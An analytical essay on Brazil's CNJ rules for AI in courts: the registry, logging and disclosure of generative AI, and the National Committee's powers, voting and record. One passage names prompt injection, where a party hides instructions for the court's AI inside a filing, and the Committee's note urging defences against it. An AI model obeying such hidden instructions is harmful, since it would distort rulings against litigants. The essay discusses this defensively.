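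Only 51 of the 157 projects were registered in Sinapses. The courts planned to register another 42 soon, had no intention of registering 21, and described 24 as incompatible or outside the requirement, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. Article 24 requires courts to register every AI system in development or use, so they may not choose to leave one unregistered. The CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), the minutes of a Committee meeting on 5 December 2025, gives the number of registered projects as 55 and describes engagement with the platform as low. The CNJ did not break down the registered projects by risk level.

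Courts rated six projects as high risk but listed an algorithmic impact assessment among the documents of only two projects, and the CNJ did not report whether either assessment was public. Thirteen projects had public performance reports, and 70 had no performance reports at all. The source code of 95 projects was open to auditors inside the court but not to outsiders, and the code of 12 was proprietary and closed to audit. Courts described 56 projects as fully compliant with the resolution.

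At the December meeting, the Committee discussed rebuilding the platform as "Sinapses 2.0", a register of documents about each system, including systems that courts buy or borrow. Continuous updates by the courts would replace the annual surveys. A register would suit commercial language models better than a platform designed to store models.

### Logging AI use and telling the parties

Article 19, paragraph 6, requires courts to automatically log the use of generative AI in drafting, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The judge decides whether to disclose that use in the text. The CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) reports answers from 51 courts, mostly from their IT staff, collected between 6 and 18 November 2025. Eighteen courts said that the question about logging did not apply to them. Of the remaining 33 courts, 16 logged generative AI in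 decisions automatically, 13 kept no specific record and four were developing one.

Even a working log can record only what happens inside the court's own system, so it won't show that a judge pasted in text from a private chatbot. Article 19 therefore requires judges to tell their court about private tools, and managers to do so for their staff. The court passes the combined information to the Committee. Twelve of the 51 courts told the CNJ that they relied on personal accounts, half of them free ones, and 23 had no formal guidance on personal use.

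Moreira Junior, in *Transparência Qualificada e Uso Ético da Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário*, defends the CNJ's choice as adequate and proportionate. Under this "qualified transparency", the court must keep an internal record, and parties or third parties with a legitimate interest can obtain access. There are also practical arguments for the CNJ's choice. The judge signs the decision and is responsible for it, and a party can appeal against bad reasoning regardless of who drafted it. Judges have long worked from their clerks' drafts without disclosing it. A compulsory notice might also quickly lose its meaning. Corcioli, the São Paulo judge whom Galf interviewed, built AI into his whole team's workflow, and in an office like his nearly every judgment would carry the same sentence.

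The comparison with clerks is the weakest of these arguments, because language models make mistakes that clerks rarely make. The Rio manual warns of non-existent legal references and accidental changes to amounts, dates and deadlines. It also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI inside a document. A defendant has good reason to check the claimant's petition for such instructions, but only if she knows that an AI tool read it.

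Access on request has the same problem, since a party must suspect AI use before asking about it, and article 19 gives her no express right to see the log. Article 21 helps a little by requiring electronic case systems that use AI to list the models on their main screen, with the version and the Sinapses code. A lawyer can learn from this that the court runs a drafting tool, but not whether the judge used it in a particular case. Showing the parties the existing log entry would take little effort and would not change the text of the judgment. The argument for showing it is strongest where the tool helped to write the reasons, and fairly weak where it corrected the grammar.

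Leaving the choice to judges has produced little disclosure. Motta's 5.5% figure, from CNJ data, counts only judges who disclose systematically, not those who do so occasionally. It also depends on what judges regard as use, since a judge who asks a chatbot only to tidy a paragraph may see nothing to declare. Still, the figure is low enough that when a judgment doesn't mention AI, a litigant can't tell whether the judge used it.

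The state court of Amazonas has gone further than the CNJ. Its 26 appellate judges approved Resolution 29/2026 on 28 July, according to *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado* (Júnior, 2026). Judges, staff and other collaborators must use Projudi, the court's case-management system, to declare any use of AI in decisions or in work that influences their content. Declarations were to become compulsory within 90 days, which means late October if the period ran from the vote, and a full monitoring system was to follow within 120 days.

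The Amazonas court exempted purely instrumental uses: correcting text, formatting, translation, summaries for organising work and drafts of routine procedural orders. The exemption is sensible for grammar and formatting but doubtful for summaries, which can leave out important details. Unlike the CNJ, the court set explicit penalties, starting with a guidance notice, followed by a warning for repeat breaches and disciplinary proceedings in serious or persistent cases. It will also publish statistics on AI use. The rule's effect on litigants depends on whether they can see the declaration in Projudi or whether it stays inside the court, like the CNJ's log.

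## The National Committee: membership, powers and record

Article 15 created the Committee to write the rules on which several of the duties described so far depend. The Committee can also intervene when a court rates the risk of its own tool too low.

### Who sits and who votes

| Origin of members | Seats listed in 2025 | Rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNJ councillors | 2 (3 since March 2026) | Voice and vote |
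| Judges seconded to the CNJ | 2 | Voice and vote |
| CNJ staff | 2 | Voice and vote |
| Governing councils of the federal and labour courts | 2 | Voice and vote |
| Appellate judges from state, federal, labour and electoral courts | 4 | Voice and vote |
| National schools for judges (Enfam and Enamat) | 2 | Voice and vote |
| Judges nominated by judges' associations | 4 | Voice and vote |
| OAB | 2 | Voice only |
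| Public prosecutors | 2 | Voice only |
| Public defenders | 2 | Voice only |
| Civil society | 2 | Voice only |

The membership numbers in article 15 are inconsistent. The CNJ announced 14 full members and 13 alternates, a total of 27, but listed only 26 seats. The number of alternates is probably a miscount. If both councillors are full members and the other 24 seats are split evenly between full members and alternates, there are 14 full members and 12 alternates.

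In Resolution 674 of March 2026, the CNJ removed both totals and added a third councillor. At least one of the three must belong to its technology commission, and one must be the councillor responsible for the CNJ's own handling of personal data. The CNJ didn't change the paragraph that makes "the other" councillor vice-president, so it is now unclear which of the two others holds that post.

Three councillors attended from the first meeting, on 30 September 2025. The CNJ's *Ata n. 2349177* (2025), the minutes of that meeting, lists Daniela Madeira (then president), Rodrigo Badaró and João Paulo Schoucair.

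The latest list of members is in the CNJ's *Portaria nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025), as amended up to 30 March 2026. Badaró has been president since February and Schoucair is vice-president. The list has no third councillor, although Resolution 674 already provided for one. It may also be out of date, because it shows Ilan Presser as the representative of Enfam, while the CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 269 de 16 de junho de 2026* (2026) identifies him as a CNJ councillor. That ordinance updated more than twenty others, but not Portaria nº 270.

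The full member for civil society is Natacha Moraes de Oliveira, the head of technology at the Supreme Federal Court. A senior court official is a strange choice to represent civil society, though she may well be qualified, since article 15 prefers people with recognised expertise in fields such as AI and information technology. Her alternate, a law professor, also normally speaks without a vote.

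### What the Committee can do

The Committee's most direct power over a court is to change the risk level of its AI systems. It can do so on its own initiative or after a reasoned request, and must publish a technical report explaining why. If it raises a drafting tool from low to high risk, the court takes on heavier duties. The consequence is harsher for external commercial models, which may not be used for high-risk purposes at all. The resolution doesn't specify whether a court must suspend a reclassified tool while it works to meet the heavier duties.

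The Committee can also order an impact assessment without changing a system's risk level, if the order is proportionate and respects the court's autonomy "as far as possible". It could do so for a summarisation tool that belongs on the low-risk list but handles thousands of cases involving poor litigants.

It must **review the high-risk list** at least once a year. Article 17 tells it to consider:

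- proven harm to fundamental rights or to the use of essential services;
- high potential for material or moral damage, properly measured;
- significant effects on vulnerable groups;
- results that are irreversible or hard to reverse;
- a documented history of civil or administrative liability;
- little transparency, explainability or auditability;
- data from which people are easy to identify.

The CNJ gave these criteria no weights and did not say how many a use must meet. Several require harm that someone has already proved, measured or documented, which is hard to show in courts where litigants often don't know that a tool was involved. The criteria on opacity and vulnerable groups are more useful, because the Committee can apply them before anyone sues.

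It is also unclear who changes the annex. Under Article 16, the Committee assesses whether an update is needed, but its internal rules of April 2026 provide for a vote on the update itself. Because the CNJ's plenary approved the resolution containing the annex, the safer course is for the Committee to propose a change and the plenary to adopt it.

Under article 37, high-risk biometric systems need the Committee's permission before development. This is its only power to approve individual systems in advance. For other high-risk tools, a court registers the project and goes ahead.

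The Committee can also review commercial tools that judges and staff use on private licences. If a supplier breaks the conditions on matters such as data use, or there is good reason to fear that it will, the Committee may ban the tool, require data safeguards or limit the tool to low-risk uses. The limit to low-risk uses adds little, since article 19 already bars privately licensed tools from high-risk work. The Committee can reopen its decision if the supplier changes its terms.

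The Committee can also set the minimum frequency of audits, deadlines for reports and registration, and a deadline for correction when it finds that a system breaks the rules.

### What it cannot do

If a court misses that deadline, the Committee cannot penalize it, because article 40 makes the Committee's monitoring non-disciplinary. The Committee can only call for an audit or refer the breach to another body, such as an inspectorate with authority over the judge or court. When a court reports an adverse event, the Committee can only recommend corrective action.

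The CNJ's plenary can confirm, change, take over or shelve anything the Committee does, on its own initiative or on request. A court that objects to a reclassification can therefore ask the plenary to review it, and a bar association can do the same if its petition fails.

The CNJ describes the Committee in the internal rules as an advisory body that helps the council. That description fits poorly with the Committee's powers to reclassify systems and order assessments. The Committee is probably most effective when a court wants to comply and needs to know how. It depends on the plenary and the inspectorates when a court refuses.

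### From petition to vote

Suppose a state bar association believes that a court's drafting tool is deciding cases, and asks the Committee to rate it high risk. Under the internal rules, the secretariat opens a file and the president either asks for missing information or appoints a rapporteur. The rapporteur has 30 days to report and propose a decision, which can be extended by another 30. Any voting member may then take up to 15 days to study the case, also extendable once. These steps can take 90 days, not counting the wait for meetings.

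The petition doesn't suspend the tool in the meantime. In a proven emergency the president can act alone, but must give reasons, tell the members at once and submit the measure to them afterwards.

The president can dismiss a request immediately if it clearly falls outside the Committee's powers, remains unintelligible after the petitioner has had a chance to complete it, or asks for something the Committee plainly cannot do. The petitioner has five days to ask for reconsideration. If the president upholds the dismissal, the members decide at their next meeting. But only the full Committee can dismiss requests from the OAB, prosecutors, public defenders and federal public bodies.

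An ordinary litigant or a digital-rights group has no such protection. But either can ask for reclassification, because article 9 allows it after any "reasoned" request and doesn't limit who may make one.

### Six votes up, four votes down

A meeting needs a majority of the voting members, and most decisions need a simple majority of those present. The CNJ requires an absolute majority of all voting members for six kinds of decision: updating the annex, raising a system's risk level, reviewing private tools, setting general standards that add duties, authorising high-risk biometrics, and ordering an impact assessment that restricts a court's autonomy.

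The number of votes is uncertain because the list of members doesn't show which of the four judges from the associations are full members and which are alternates. The listed appointments produce eleven votes if two of these judges are full members and thirteen if all four are.

The committee has eleven voting members, and six make a quorum. Raising a tool's risk level takes six votes regardless of attendance, so if only six members attend, they must be unanimous. At a meeting of that size, lowering the level takes four votes, though a 3–3 tie could be enough because the president has the casting vote.

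The Committee can also vote electronically, normally over at least five working days, and members who don't respond count as absent. Four of the eleven members can insist on a meeting instead.

Requiring broad agreement to raise a rating makes sense, because a higher rating costs a court money and limits its autonomy, which the Committee must respect under article 9. However, the main risk of a wrong rating falls on litigants. If a tool that weighs evidence is wrongly rated low risk, they lose the compulsory impact assessment and regular audits. A cautious rule would make it at least as hard to lower a rating as to raise it. The CNJ was cautious in this way about biometrics, where approval needs an absolute majority.

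### Should judges supervise judges?

Data Privacy Brasil's *IA e as mudanças no judiciário brasileiro* (2025) counts the Committee among the resolution's most relevant innovations. The objection is that the people who benefit from these tools also control their supervision. Brochado and Soares's concern about judicial self-regulation applies most directly to the Committee's voting rules.

The best argument for the present arrangement is judicial independence. A body that can restrict how judges research, draft and weigh evidence could put pressure on their decisions, so outsiders shouldn't control it. Judges also know which parts of a case file matter and where a summary is likely to mislead. The excluded groups also have their own interests. Prosecutors and public defenders appear on opposite sides of criminal cases, and either might want a tool restricted because it hurts their side.

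These are good reasons to deny outsiders a majority, but they don't justify denying them any vote. Six of the CNJ's 15 members are outsiders with a vote: two prosecutors, two lawyers and two citizens chosen by Congress. The Supreme Federal Court accepted that mixture when it upheld the council in 2005. It is hard to see why a committee below the council needs more protection from outsiders than the council does.

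The argument about neutrality has a similar weakness. The judges' associations represent their members' professional interests, yet they nominate four voting members. If their nominees can vote on how much supervision judges need, the OAB's interest in the subject is a poor reason to exclude it.

The phrase "judges supervising judges" is also slightly too simple. Badaró is a lawyer, as Maldaner (2026) notes in *Sem cuidados, não teremos Justiça*, and Schoucair came to the CNJ from the Bahia prosecutors' office. But they sit as CNJ councillors, and judges hold most of the other votes. Members without a vote can still influence a case, since the president may appoint a non-voting member as rapporteur, with a voting member to review the proposal.

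The minutes include two requests from outside the judiciary. In the CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025), from 7 November 2025, the Committee considered it premature to share the courts' AI tools with lawyers before it had a secure environment and a survey of existing systems. The Attorney General's Office wanted government lawyers included in the articles on impact assessments and on the Committee's membership. The Committee referred this to a working group, to be considered with other changes once the resolution had had time to settle. Resolution 674 later changed the membership without giving government lawyers a seat. The minutes record no vote on either request, so it isn't clear that voting rights would have changed the result.

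Outsiders also matter because they notice mistakes. A judge's assistant told Galf about a judgment that named witnesses who had never been part of the case, which the court corrected after one of the parties objected. Another assistant, in Minas Gerais, said that colleagues still used private tools such as ChatGPT without reporting it, even though the state court had its own AI assistant that logs the judge, the case and the commands. A national committee will rarely see problems like these unless someone close to the case reports them.

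Giving the OAB, prosecutors, defenders and civil society one vote each would leave judges with a clear majority. It would also let these groups' objections affect close votes. The independence argument seems to me too weak to rule this out.

### What the Committee had delivered by December 2026

The CNJ did not appoint the Committee's members until 27 August 2025, after the resolution had taken effect. At their first meeting, the members set up five working groups, including one to review the annex and design methods for risk classification and impact assessment. According to the CNJ minutes, that group intended to give each court a protocol for its own analysis, not to validate the courts' systems. This was realistic, because members are unpaid and keep their regular jobs, and the secretariat now consists of a judge and two CNJ employees, too few to check every AI project the courts have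 reported. But the Committee can't use its power to reclassify systems without examining them individually.

By 5 December 2025, about three months before the courts' 12-month deadline, most courts either hadn't assessed whether they complied with the resolution or were still adapting, according to the CNJ minutes. Badaró wrote in Correio Braziliense (2026) on 12 March that the Committee's internal rules had been approved, but the CNJ's president issued them only on 23 April, more than a month after the deadline. Until then, the Committee could take decisions because it had agreed at its first meeting to vote by simple majority, but petitioners had no published procedure to follow.

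In May 2026 the Committee approved its first technical statement, urging courts to protect their AI tools against hidden instructions in court filings. The plenary unanimously ratified it on 9 June (CNJ, *Nota Técnica*, 2026).

The main documents that courts need were still missing from the public record in early December 2026:

| Task | Article | Public result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria for assessing risk | 9 | None found |
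| Requirements for impact assessments | 14 | None found |
| Audit and monitoring protocol | 41 | None found |
| Good-practice manual | 19 | None found from the Committee |
| Annual report | 18 | None found |
| Yearly review of the high-risk list | 11 | None found |
| Reclassification of a system | 9 and 16 | No technical report found |

The resolution requires the Committee to publish its annual report and the reasons for any reclassification, so the absence of both is fairly strong evidence that it has not completed a report or a reclassification. The yearly review is also overdue, even counting from the Committee's first meeting in September 2025. Drafts may exist inside the working groups, and the Committee may have advised courts informally.

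Article 19 makes the Committee responsible for a national manual in plain language, covering suitable and forbidden uses, recommended settings and ways to correct errors. The Rio manual that Queiroz described can partly make up for the lack of a national one, but it can't settle how courts elsewhere should interpret the rules.

The missing assessment requirements matter more, because courts are supposed to have them before they start an impact assessment. Without them, a court with a high-risk tool can design its own assessment and risk having to redo it, or wait and leave the tool's effects on litigants unexamined. Waiting is hard to defend if judges are already using the tool, since the court has a duty to assess it and the resolution doesn't suspend that duty while the court waits for the Committee to act.
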